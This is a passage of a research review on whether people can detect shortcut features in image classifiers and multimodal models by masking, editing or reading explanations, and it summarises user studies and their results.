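Colour is easier to separate, but with a filter rather than a brush. Turning a photograph grey removes its colour and leaves most of the rest. The older ResNet-50 in Burgert and colleagues' study kept 92% of its accuracy on grey pictures. Medical classifiers depended on colour much more, and their accuracy fell substantially without it on most of the five medical collections in the study. The exception was chest X-rays, which are already grey. A drop in accuracy alone is not evidence of a shortcut, because colour can be proper evidence in a photograph of a skin lesion.

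### Blur, cameras and scanners

A background blur is a property of a region. In one experiment, Adebayo and colleagues made it a shortcut by blurring the backgrounds of training pictures from a single class. A user who covers the background of such a picture removes both the blur and the scenery. The score should fall, which would show that something in the background matters, but the obvious guess would be the scenery. To identify the blur, the user would have to sharpen the scenery, or blur the background of a picture from another class.

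Camera traits are even harder to erase because every part of the picture can carry them. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders, the parts of vision models that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from those numbers. They covered the central 95% of each picture so that the classifier could not use the photograph's subject. On a picture 224 pixels wide, this left a frame about three pixels wide, and the encoders could no longer recognise objects. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained on pictures paired with captions, and more than 30% of the time with some of them.

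Erasing almost the whole photograph left the trace detectable. A user who covers one region after another would find no region that removes it, and might take this as evidence that the model has no shortcut.

An encoder can record which camera took a photograph without its decisions depending on that information, so Ramos and colleagues ran a second test. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a collection. The encoders did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. At least one fell from near-perfect to below 85%, because it treated a shared camera as a sign of similarity.

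The medical counterpart is a hip fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner, according to a 2019 study cited by Adebayo and colleagues. A patient could cover either the fracture or the rest of the hip and see the score fall both times, without learning anything about the scanner's effect. Comparing images of the same hip from two scanners would be more informative. To test for reliance on compression traces, a user could save the same file at a different quality and see whether the score changes.

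### Shortcuts in multimodal models

Multimodal models take a picture and a written question, then reply in words. Their training is far broader than an ImageNet classifier's, but studies from 2025 and 2026 find the same kinds of shortcut in them.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to suggest things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. A separate program sorted photographs by whether they contained the cue, and the researchers asked five models whether the object was present. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, fell from 96.9% to 86.4%. The cues also led to false sightings. In photographs without the object, Qwen3.5 reported it 6.8% of the time when the cue was present and 0.3% when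 it was absent.

These figures compare different photographs rather than edits of the same one. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or darker than a hydrant on a street, so the cue may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also kept the cue with the largest effect for each object, which inflates the averages somewhat, although the effects exceeded those of a random baseline. The newest of the five models dates from February 2026, and the results may not hold for stronger models released since.

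One of their experiments is close to an erasure. They removed the object's patches from COCO pictures before the model processed them, then asked whether the object was there. Qwen2-VL answered yes for 35.3% of the pictures with a strong cue and 15.1% of those without one. The second figure shows that the removal itself causes many false detections, perhaps because the pictures are so unusual. The difference of about 20 points is therefore better evidence than the 35.3% alone that the surroundings matter. Adding a warning about misleading cues to the question did not reliably help the models.

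Written words affect these models much as watermarks affect classifiers. *PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models can tell a sarcastic caption from one that merely doesn't match its picture. Inserting a few words into the pictures lowered one model's accuracy on the mismatched captions from 85.9% to as little as 9.4%. Erasing parts of the original pictures could not have revealed this effect, because they did not contain the words. Adding cues can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Two of the models answered "not sarcastic" to nearly everything, so the added cues had little room to change their answers.

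Traces of cameras and file compression may also reach multimodal models through their encoders. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 encoders, and those trained on pictures and captions, such as CLIP, were the most sensitive to these traces. Many multimodal models use an encoder of this kind, but the researchers did not test whether the traces change the complete models' answers.

### What each edit would show

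The expected results below assume that the classifier uses the shortcut, that the fill adds no evidence, and that no other cue makes up for the missing one.

| Shortcut | Possible edit with a brush | Expected result | Edit that needs more than a brush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark or hospital tag | Cover the mark, then an equal area elsewhere | The score falls much more for the mark | Paste the mark onto pictures with other labels |
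| Background | Cover the background, then only the object | The score may hold after the first edit, and the label often survives the second | Swap in a background from another class |
| Padding added by software | Cover the nearest edge of the photograph | The score may change, but the edge gets the credit | Change the method of padding |
| Position of the object | Cover the object | The score falls whether or not position matters | Move the object |
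| Texture | Cover the inside of the object, or all but a patch | The score changes, but shape and colour have changed too | Smooth or replace the texture |
| Colour | Cover the coloured area | The score falls, but texture and shape are gone too | Turn the picture grey or recolour it |
| Background blur | Cover the background | The score falls, as it would if the scenery mattered | Sharpen the background, or blur another picture's |
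| Camera, scanner or compression trace | Cover any region | The trace survives in the rest, and no region stands out | Compare the same subject from two devices, or compress the file again |

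## Have users found shortcuts by editing images themselves?

A patient user could in principle expose a shortcut based on a watermark or a background by using a brush to isolate the watermark or separate the object from its background. Few researchers have watched people try. In the closest study, non-experts masked parts of photographs to look for gender bias in a captioning model. Other studies involved machine-learning experts, ready-made edits, or text instead of pictures. No published study appears to have measured how often lay users find an unknown shortcut by painting, or how often they report one that the model does not use.

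### Masking photographs to look for gender bias

In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026) asked 60 non-experts to audit an image-captioning model, which writes a sentence about a picture. Each participant used one of three web interfaces. The baseline version helped people interpret pictures and captions, form hypotheses and organise their evidence. The masking version added a tool for hiding parts of an image, and the filtering version added one for finding pictures by the words in their captions.

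Gender bias in captions can come from a shortcut. If most people holding tools in the training photographs were men, the model might write "man" whenever a picture contains a spanner, whoever is holding it. A user can test this by masking the spanner and reading the new caption.

Participants found a range of gender biases, and the interface affected what they noticed and how they interpreted it. The masking tool let them test particular visual cues and the surrounding context in detail. The filtering tool revealed broader differences in the language the model used for women and men.

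The gulf of evaluation predicts roughly this division. A mask shows what happens to one picture, while a word filter shows many captions together, so the user can see a pattern without remembering each case. But the comparison covers the kinds of bias people found, not how often each group was right.

The participants were similar to the lay users Yun has in mind, and they worked with real photographs and a working model. But they had much more guidance than someone looking for an unknown shortcut. They knew they were looking for gender bias, and all 80 photographs came from a set the researchers had selected for gender bias in occupational settings. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this steered people towards occupational stereotypes and left out other harms, such as those involving race, age or disability. It also made success more likely, because people had a good chance of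 finding something in almost any picture they opened.

The model was an ordinary pretrained one, with no planted bias against which to check participants' reports. If a participant reported that an apron made the model write "woman", someone would have to mask aprons in many photographs and count the changed captions before scoring the report as a hit or a false alarm.

*Construction of Model Behavior by Novices through Interaction with Machine Learning*, Mohammadzadeh's doctoral thesis, which includes this study, adds that the choice of tool influenced how people became confident in their interpretations. Testing the fifth prediction, that people's confidence would exceed their accuracy, would require comparing their confidence with a measure of accuracy.

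### One photograph in detail

In *Designing for Friction*, Mohammadzadeh (2026) gives a first-person account of using a brush to edit images for a captioning model. The brush is adjustable in size and can cover any region, and the model writes a new caption after each edit. The user can then drag each picture and its caption onto a canvas, arrange the variants side by side and add notes. Users therefore have less to remember than with Yun's prototype.

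One photograph showed Mohammadzadeh in a lift with a gender-fluid friend. The first caption misgendered the friend and put little emphasis on Mohammadzadeh. As Mohammadzadeh masked out the friend, the captions moved towards "woman taking a selfie". Mohammadzadeh writes, "I only became visible to the system once I masked them out."

The captions support that reading for this photograph. They do not show why the model misgendered the friend, because the mask hid the friend's hair, clothes and body together. Hiding only the hair, then only the clothes, would have tested those cues separately. The change is also less surprising than it seems, since a captioner that describes whoever is visible will describe the one person left.

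Mohammadzadeh argues that masking reveals the model's own priorities, because it removes information without suggesting what the caption should say. But masks can also influence the output. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, blacked-out squares pushed a classifier towards "crossword puzzle", and a captioner might similarly describe the mask itself. Mohammadzadeh, who designed the tool and has training in machine learning, presents the account as one person's partial view.

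### Choosing from ready-made edits

A tool can offer users a menu of edits so that they don't have to paint. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interactivity x Explainability* with 24 people and mock-ups of a bird classifier's explanations. There were three types of explanation: a heat map, a bar chart of named features such as "yellow crown", and image regions that resembled regions in the training pictures. Each type had a static version and three interactive ones, one of which let people edit the bird.

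The editing version had a menu for each of six parts of the bird. Each menu offered the original appearance and one alternative, such as a red wing or a blue one. Each selection changed the picture and could also change the predicted species and the explanation. Participants had about two minutes with each explanation before naming the most and least important parts of the bird.

Twelve of the 24 participants found the edits overwhelming, and 11 struggled to separate causes because the inputs depended on one another. One said, "it's hard to reason about the combination of influences". Nine mentioned the number of possible pictures, which was $2^6 = 64$ with six menus of two options each.

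Twelve participants also found the editing version confusing and hard to interpret, including five with little experience of either machine learning or birds. *How Do You Take Your Ice Cream?* (Panigrahi, 2025), a thesis on the same study, reports that only six participants were in that group. They were the closest the study had to lay users, although all participants had an academic or research affiliation.

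In 61 of the 72 trials with the editor, participants changed one part of the picture at a time and restored it before trying another. This method makes it clear which edit changed the model's output. But someone who uses it on all six menus sees only seven of the 64 possible pictures, counting the original, and none with two changes at once.

Changing one part at a time cannot expose redundant cues, such as a red wing and a black face that are each enough to identify a species. A person would have to change both together to discover the pair, and participants found such combinations hard to think about.

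The editor did help some participants learn what the display meant. The static bar charts, which put a line through the name of any feature absent from the picture, confused sixteen participants. Six read the charts more accurately after editing the bird and watching the chart change. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly among the four versions.

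In an example from Panigrahi, changing the bird's back from solid to striped leaves the predicted species unchanged but moves the heat map slightly to the right, and the user has to decide whether that movement means anything. Since the explanations were mock-ups, the study could not test whether people would find a shortcut in a working classifier.

### Telling a model where to look

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) used a working bird classifier and scored people's decisions. For each photograph, the classifier finds 50 similar training pictures and compares each one with the photograph patch by patch. Participants could choose which squares of a seven-by-seven grid the comparison should use. Leaving out a square resembles erasing it, but nothing has to be filled in.

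In the paper's example, the classifier mistakes a cardinal for a summer tanager when it uses patches from the bird's body. When the user adds the beak, it predicts "cardinal". Participants had to accept or reject the classifier's original label. Half the labels were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. They were right 73.57% of the time when they could steer the classifier and 72.68% when they had only a static explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. On pictures the classifier had mislabelled, they were right 59.39% of the time with steering and 60.13% with the static explanation.

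The results varied with what people saw after steering.

| Original label | After steering | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong label | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never to the right label | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right label | 65.43% |

When a wrong label stayed the same after steering, participants did little better than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in an answer when it didn't change, whether or not it was right. These pictures may also have been harder, because a mistake that persists across several choices of patches may involve two very similar species.

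The experts understood machine learning, unlike lay users, so ignorance of how models work is unlikely to explain their poor results. But they investigated each picture only briefly, steering the classifier 1.93 times on average. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that most of the birds were already central and clearly visible, which left users little to correct, and that the classifier often could not reach the right answer however people steered it.

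The task also differs from a search for shortcuts because participants can decide correctly without finding one. If a classifier labels a cardinal correctly because of the branch it sits on, a participant who accepts the label is scored as correct. The study therefore measures whether watching a model respond helps people judge its answers, and it found no benefit.

### Experts with a three-dimensional scene

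Machine-learning researchers have noticed weaknesses in vision models by editing images interactively. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a web tool that shows a three-dimensional model of a dog or a vehicle. Users move sliders to change more than 20 properties of the scene, including the background, lighting, texture and camera angle, and the predictions of two classifiers update live. They can remove the dog's fur texture while keeping its shape, which is not possible with an eraser.

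Five researchers tried the tool, most of them in video sessions of about an hour. Two had helped design it, and a third joined the project afterwards. The researchers compared a standard classifier with an "adversarially trained" one, whose training included pictures with tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes. This training is meant to make a classifier harder to fool.

Two participants discovered that the adversarially trained classifier was very sensitive to the background. In one scene with a racing car, its confidence score for "racer" was 0.11 on grass and 0.07 on plain green. Such a small difference in one scene can't support a general conclusion, so Sietzen and colleagues ran a test devised by Xiao and colleagues, which puts objects from real photographs on misleading backgrounds. They used different networks from those in the tool. The adversarially trained network was right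 12.3% of the time and the standard one 22.3%, while guessing would give 11.1%.

The result agrees with what the two participants had seen. It would be more convincing alongside each network's accuracy on the original backgrounds, because a generally weaker network would also score lower on this test.

Three participants were surprised by how easily zooming or rotating the object disrupted the adversarially trained classifier. Sietzen and colleagues checked the rotations by rendering four objects from 28 viewpoints each and measuring how far the raw scores moved. For three of the four objects, the scores moved considerably more with the adversarially trained classifier. Sensitivity to rotation is a weakness rather than a shortcut, but this is another case where hands-on exploration led to a claim that can hold up in a separate test.

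One participant expected a classifier trained on photographs repainted in artistic styles to be more vulnerable to blur than the standard one, but in the scene the participant chose to test with the tool, it was no more vulnerable.

This is the best evidence that people can draw a correct conclusion about a model from a few edits. However, the participants were specialists, three of whom became co-authors, and they had controls that separate shape from texture. Sietzen and colleagues also selected which observations to check. They report successes but did not count participants' mistaken ideas, so the study has no false-alarm rate. No non-experts took part, though one participant suggested that they could use the tool to get a sense of how easily classifiers fail.

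### Editing text with live feedback

In the largest of these studies, *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, 173 crowdworkers edited hotel reviews and saw how the edits changed a model's answer. The model had to decide whether each review was genuine or fake. People do this with only about 60% accuracy, while the study's two models reached 87.8% and 89.8%, so the models relied on cues that most readers miss. One highlighted example suggested that a model associated the words "My" and "family" with fake reviews.

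Each participant worked through 30 reviews in about 90 minutes. For every review, they guessed the model's answer, saw whether they were right, and then edited the text to lower the model's confidence. They could rephrase the review or change irrelevant details, but could not alter the experience it described. On 20 practice reviews, most groups also saw supposedly important words highlighted. The other ten reviews were a test and had no highlights.

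Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's response to about 225 texts. Participants without highlights still correctly guessed the simpler model's answers only 53.1% of the time and the answers of BERT, the more complex model, 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The next table gives the results for BERT. A "flip" means that an edit changed the model's answer.

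| Help during practice | Correct guesses | Reviews flipped in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| Highlights from LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Highlights from integrated gradients, another automatic method | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from a simple model that imitates BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
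| The same highlights and a list of 40 typical words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

The list gave the 20 words most strongly associated with each answer, so it described the model in general instead of one review. People who had practised with the list flipped the model's answer on far more reviews than people who had no help, but they were no better at guessing the model's answers.

The participants had hundreds of chances to test hypotheses by editing images and watching how the model responded, but they still missed most of what it relied on. This casts doubt on the paper's view that people can validate any hypothesis about the model this way.

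But the low guessing score probably understates what people learned. It covers all 30 reviews, including guesses people made before seeing the model do anything. Predicting an answer also requires weighing many words together, so a person might discover one real cue and still guess badly. The researchers chose the editing measures partly for this reason.

The comparison with images has limits too. A review contains dozens of words that might matter, and a watermark may be easier to suspect than the word "family". Participants also earned a bonus for every flip and every correct guess, but none for explaining what the model relied on. Someone trying to flip an answer may keep changing words until something works, without learning much about why.

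### Schools and public audits

Much of the newer work with non-experts concerns text-to-image generators. *WeAudit* (2025) reports a three-week study in which 45 users audited Stable Diffusion with a system that helped them investigate, discuss and report harms. In *Learning AI Auditing* (2025), 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 spent a two-week workshop auditing the model behind Effect House, a tool for making TikTok filters. They chose what to audit, analysed their data and presented the results.

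These studies suggest that people without technical training can organise an investigation when they have time and support. But part of the task is easier with an image generator, because users can see the bias in its pictures, such as when it draws a man nearly every time someone asks for a person. A classifier's reliance on a watermark appears only as a change in a score, and the user has to work out which cue caused it.

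In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025), three experts exploring gender found 20 concepts with a possible bias. They also found that Stable Diffusion 3 tended to produce men when asked only for a picture of a person. Someone testing a list of suspected stereotypes could miss such a general tendency. With a classifier, users could similarly look at its answers for many ordinary pictures before deciding what to erase.

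Members of the public have also found problems in deployed image models. Twitter's own tests failed to detect bias in its image-cropping software, but users found it by testing the software in ways the company had not anticipated. Cases like this show that lay users sometimes succeed, especially when many of them can compare results. But these cases are weak evidence of how often users succeed, because confirmed suspicions spread widely while mistaken ones may never be recorded.

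In other studies, novices train the model themselves. *How do People Train a Machine?* (2021) examines how novices teach a program to recognise sketches and what they misunderstand about it. In Mohammadzadeh's thesis, small groups trained an image classifier together and discussed questions such as how varied their examples should be. Training a model could teach people how data shape its answers, which the physicians in the heartbeat study did not consider until the researchers explained it. That lesson may or may not help people find a shortcut in somebody else's classifier.

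### The missing experiment

In the missing test, researchers would plant a shortcut in a classifier, give lay users the classifier and a brush but no hint about what to look for, and count hits and false alarms.

Two classifiers would be enough to start. One would be trained on pictures in which a small tag appears mainly on horses, and the other on a set in which the tag appears equally often on every kind of picture and so predicts nothing. The researchers would confirm that only the first classifier relied on the tag, for instance with the score that Adebayo and colleagues use. They would also check that covering the tag in the tool visibly changed the first classifier's answer. Otherwise, a failure to find the shortcut might be due to the fill or saturation rather than the user.

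Participants in both groups would paint on the same photographs, tags included. If the tag were missing from the pictures in the comparison group, nobody there could blame it, and the false-alarm rate would be misleadingly low. The photographs would need some planning too. If one in five had a tag and each person received ten at random, the chance of seeing no tag at all would be

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

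About one person in nine would then fail because of the draw.

After painting, participants would write down what they thought the classifier relied on. People who did not know which classifier each participant had used would score the answers. The question would be open-ended because a checklist that included "tag in the corner" would give participants the idea. Similarly, only a person's first classifier offers a fair test of an unknown shortcut, because anyone who finds a tag in one model will look for a tag in the next.

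A third and fourth group, one for each classifier, should see the same photographs and original scores without being able to edit anything. Some people will suspect a tag just from looking at it. If these groups distinguish the two classifiers as well as the painters did, then editing did not help.

The samples would need to be larger than in most of the studies above. Suppose that 50 people probe each classifier, and that 60% of one group and 40% of the other blame the tag. The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is 0.20, with a 95% margin of error of

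$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50}} \approx 0.19$$

The true difference could be almost zero or nearly 0.4. With 200 people per classifier, the margin would shrink to about 0.10.

A result for one tag would apply only to that tag. Repeating the experiment with a background as the shortcut would test something people can erase but may not suspect. Repeating it with a camera trace would test whether people report finding nothing or blame an irrelevant part of the picture.

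## How well do people find shortcuts from other evidence about a model?

Several research groups have planted a shortcut in a classifier and asked people to find it from prepared pictures, scores or explanations. The participants couldn't edit the images, so they didn't have to decide where to paint, but they also couldn't test a suspicion by covering part of an image. In some of these studies nearly everyone found the shortcut, and in others people did no better than guessing.

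### Two animals made of blocks

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, invented two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that no participant would know anything about them beforehand. Each animal has eight blocks, four for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair sits closer to the middle of the body on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The software that draws them can also change their colour, block shape and posture, and the background colour.

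The position of the movable legs is a number between 0 and 1. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so the legs give no information in the range where the two overlap. The researchers planted a colour bias there, making Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a classifier that learned colour could get more of the ambiguous pictures right. The colours gradually evened out away from the overlap, so many obvious Stretchies were blue.

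They biased the shape of the blocks in the opposite way. Obvious Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and obvious Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape didn't help with the ambiguous pictures. Background and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

The trained network was right on 96.7% of test pictures. Sixt and colleagues measured what it relied on by changing one property at a time and counting how often its answer flipped. They also calculated $R^2$, which is near 1 if changing the property moves the network's score in a predictable direction and near 0 if the movement is random.

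| Property changed | Answers that flipped | $R^2$ | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.93 | Relevant |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.75 | Relevant |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 | Relevant |
| Bending (part of posture) | 3.6% | 0.00 | Irrelevant |
| Colour of the background | 2.6% | 0.01 | Irrelevant |

The model did use colour as a shortcut, but only weakly. Bending the animal flipped the model's answer almost as often as changing its blocks did, so a participant who thought posture mattered was wrong according to the researchers' answer key but had some reason to think so.

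The participants all had an academic degree and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and the display they would use, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test twice. The participants were lay users, but better prepared than most people who might use a painting tool. Of the 240 who completed the main study, the researchers removed 48 whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192.

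Each participant saw one of three displays. The plain grid contained nothing but 50 pictures, sorted by the model's score into five columns that ran from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other.

The second display showed counterfactuals, which are pictures altered to change the model's answer. The network could run backwards, turning its internal numbers back into a picture. The researchers shifted those numbers towards the other answer and turned them back into pictures, so each row showed one animal gradually changing as the score changed.

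The third display showed concepts, which were patterns that an automatic method found in the network's internal numbers. It illustrated each concept with five pictures and highlighted the matching regions.

Participants then marked each of the five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the model, so guessing would be correct half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Display | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture | Overall |
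|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (71 people) | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Counterfactuals (62) | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Concepts (59) | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but also led more of them to blame the background. In an earlier study with the grid alone, 49% of 43 participants found the colour bias, compared with 59% here.

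People who saw the concepts did worse than guessing on every property. Only 32% reported the colour bias, while 81% said the irrelevant background mattered. Sixt and colleagues had expected this display to do badly because highlighting a region cannot separate an animal's colour from its shape. Painting or erasing a region with a brush cannot separate them either.

The written answers help explain who missed the colour bias. One participant who saw the grid had noticed both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies and reasoned, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who expected every picture to fit a rule like this failed to find the bias. Another participant thought Peekies were more likely to be blue, though "This is not always true", and concluded that colour might help the system decide.

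The background errors had a different cause. The counterfactuals were supposed to change only features that affected the model's predictions, but they also changed the background slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.045 for the background and 0.44 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one people mentioned the background change, and 12 of them took it as a sign that the background was relevant.

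### How often would a reported shortcut be real?

A user who reports a shortcut in an unfamiliar model wants to know how likely the report is to be right. This depends on the hit rate $H$, the false-alarm rate $F$ and the share $\pi$ of models that have the shortcut at all:

$$\text{share of reports that are right} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

Nobody knows $\pi$ in general, so this example assumes that 100 of every 1,000 models have a colour bias. With the grid's hit rate of 59.2%, users would correctly report about 59 of those 100. If they wrongly reported a colour bias in 4.2% of the other 900 models, the rate at which the grid's users wrongly blamed the background, they would make about 38 false reports. About 61% of their reports would then be correct.

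| Display | Hit rate (colour) | False-alarm rate taken from | True reports | False reports | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 59.2% | Background, 4.2% | 59 | 38 | 61% |
| Grid | 59.2% | Posture, 29.6% | 59 | 266 | 18% |
| Counterfactuals | 82.3% | Background, 21.0% | 82 | 189 | 30% |

The counterfactuals do worse than the grid when both use the background, even though they helped more people find the colour bias. Most models in the example have no bias, so a rise in the false alarm rate outweighs a larger rise in the hit rate.

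This calculation is only illustrative, because it combines a hit rate for colour with a false-alarm rate for background or posture, all in the same model. People might wrongly blame colour more or less often than either. Using the false-alarm rate for posture instead of background reduces the grid's result from 61% to 18%. The 61% also depends on very few people, since only three of the 71 blamed the background. If six had, it would have been 44%. The results also depend on the assumed share of biased models. If half of all models had the bias, the three results would be 93%, 67% and 80%.

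*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports how often people could tell whether a model used a single cue, a thick black border around the picture. The researchers trained one classifier to use the border and another that did not use it. Participants, who knew about the border, looked at explanations of the model's answers for pictures with the border and judged whether it had affected those answers.

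| Explanation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share right if 10% of models use the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 27.4% | 27% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 47.4% | 15% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 50.3% | 11% |

Concept relevance propagation, the paper's own method, makes a separate heat map for each of the network's internal features and adds example pictures in which that feature mattered. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients give one heat map per picture. A report based on integrated gradients would be right 11% of the time, hardly better than the 10% someone would get by blaming the border in every model. Yet the people who used integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%.

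With all five methods the study tested, people were better at recognising when the model used the border than when it didn't. In a search among many models, even the best method would produce nearly three false reports for every true one.

### Knowing the shortcut in advance

Everyone in the border study knew which cue to consider. To find out how much such knowledge helps, Adebayo and colleagues randomly split 200 participants into two groups and told only one group about the possible shortcuts. The participants included 30 machine-learning researchers and 52 people unfamiliar with the field, and about half had trained a model.

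Participants judged models that sort dogs by breed. Some models relied on a planted shortcut, while the normal models did not. Participants saw the model's predictions and one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions in the control condition. They rated how likely they would be to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

SmoothGrad is a heat map averaged over several slightly noisy copies of the picture. TCAV scores measure how sensitive a label is to a concept such as "floppy ears" or "tag". Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much each one affected the model's error on the picture in question. The table gives the median ratings.

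| Evidence | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw an explanation but no warning gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, which indicates hesitation rather than rejection. Only people who saw both the warning and the concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the three kinds of explanation is effective when the user does not know the shortcut.

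The warning may just have made people more suspicious of both models, without improving their judgement. Among those who saw concept scores, it lowered the median rating by one point for both the shortcut model and the normal model, so the gap between them stayed the same. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and these combine experts with lay users.

A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found a shortcut. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo's participants may likewise have noticed the shortcut and recommended the model anyway.

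Concept scores depend on prior knowledge because someone has to choose a concept and collect pictures of it before the method can produce a score. A person who doesn't think of hospital tags won't ask for a score for them, and the scores for other concepts did not reveal the problem. Adebayo and colleagues also examined a method that finds candidate concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of their examples and did not work for stripes or background blur.

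With influence functions, a larger share of the top-ranked training pictures belonged to the correct class when the model relied on a shortcut. A user could take this as evidence that the model was sound, unless they noticed the same tag in picture after picture.

### Heat maps and conspicuous marks

Even a user who knows what to look for needs evidence that differs between a model with the shortcut and one without it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this for heat maps by measuring how closely each map resembled an ideal map marking only the shortcut. Their similarity score is 1 for identical maps, and they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

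Four heat-map methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for dog classifiers that relied on a tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for dog classifiers that did not. The maps marked the tag almost equally well in both cases, so a user who saw it highlighted would have little reason to think that the model used it. When the shortcut was a background blur, the same methods tended to miss it, scoring between 0.29 and 0.35 for models that relied on it.

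Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, investigated why this happens. They trained classifiers on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful shortcut. In another, half of each had it, so it didn't help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks.

The shortcut affected the model's performance. Given a random dog picture and a random cat picture, the model trained on the uneven collection ranked them correctly 92% of the time on pictures like those it was trained on, but only 79% of the time when watermarks were equally common on both animals. The other two models showed no comparable drop when tested on pictures from a different version.

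Clark and colleagues then gave the models identical test pictures, with and without the watermark, and applied five heat-map methods. With the watermark, the pixels in the watermark area received about twice the average importance, whichever model the map was supposed to explain. Without it, they received about the average. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the model had learned the watermark as a shortcut or as an uninformative mark accounted for only 2% to 3%.

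Many of the maps looked like the output of an edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier. Two of the methods also seem to have responded to the size of the input numbers. When the researchers reversed the numbers that represent light and dark without changing the visible picture, these methods gave the watermarked area less importance than before the watermark appeared.

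Clark and colleagues argue that this is a reason to re-examine the horse watermark that Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019. A heat map would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it. This criticism does not affect the tests in which Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the watermark or pasted it onto a car. Those tests are better evidence for the shortcut than the heat map is.

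Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion heat maps, and they had no human participants. Their model also relied only partly on the shortcut, since it still ranked 86% of the pairs correctly when no picture had a watermark. A model that depended on the watermark completely might have produced a more distinctive map. Still, the finding fits the border study, in which people who saw integrated gradients blamed the border about equally often for both models.

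### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known success is a small LIME experiment, reported in 2016, that used a deliberately bad classifier. Its 20 training photographs were chosen so that the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten photographs with a classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

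| Students' answers | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

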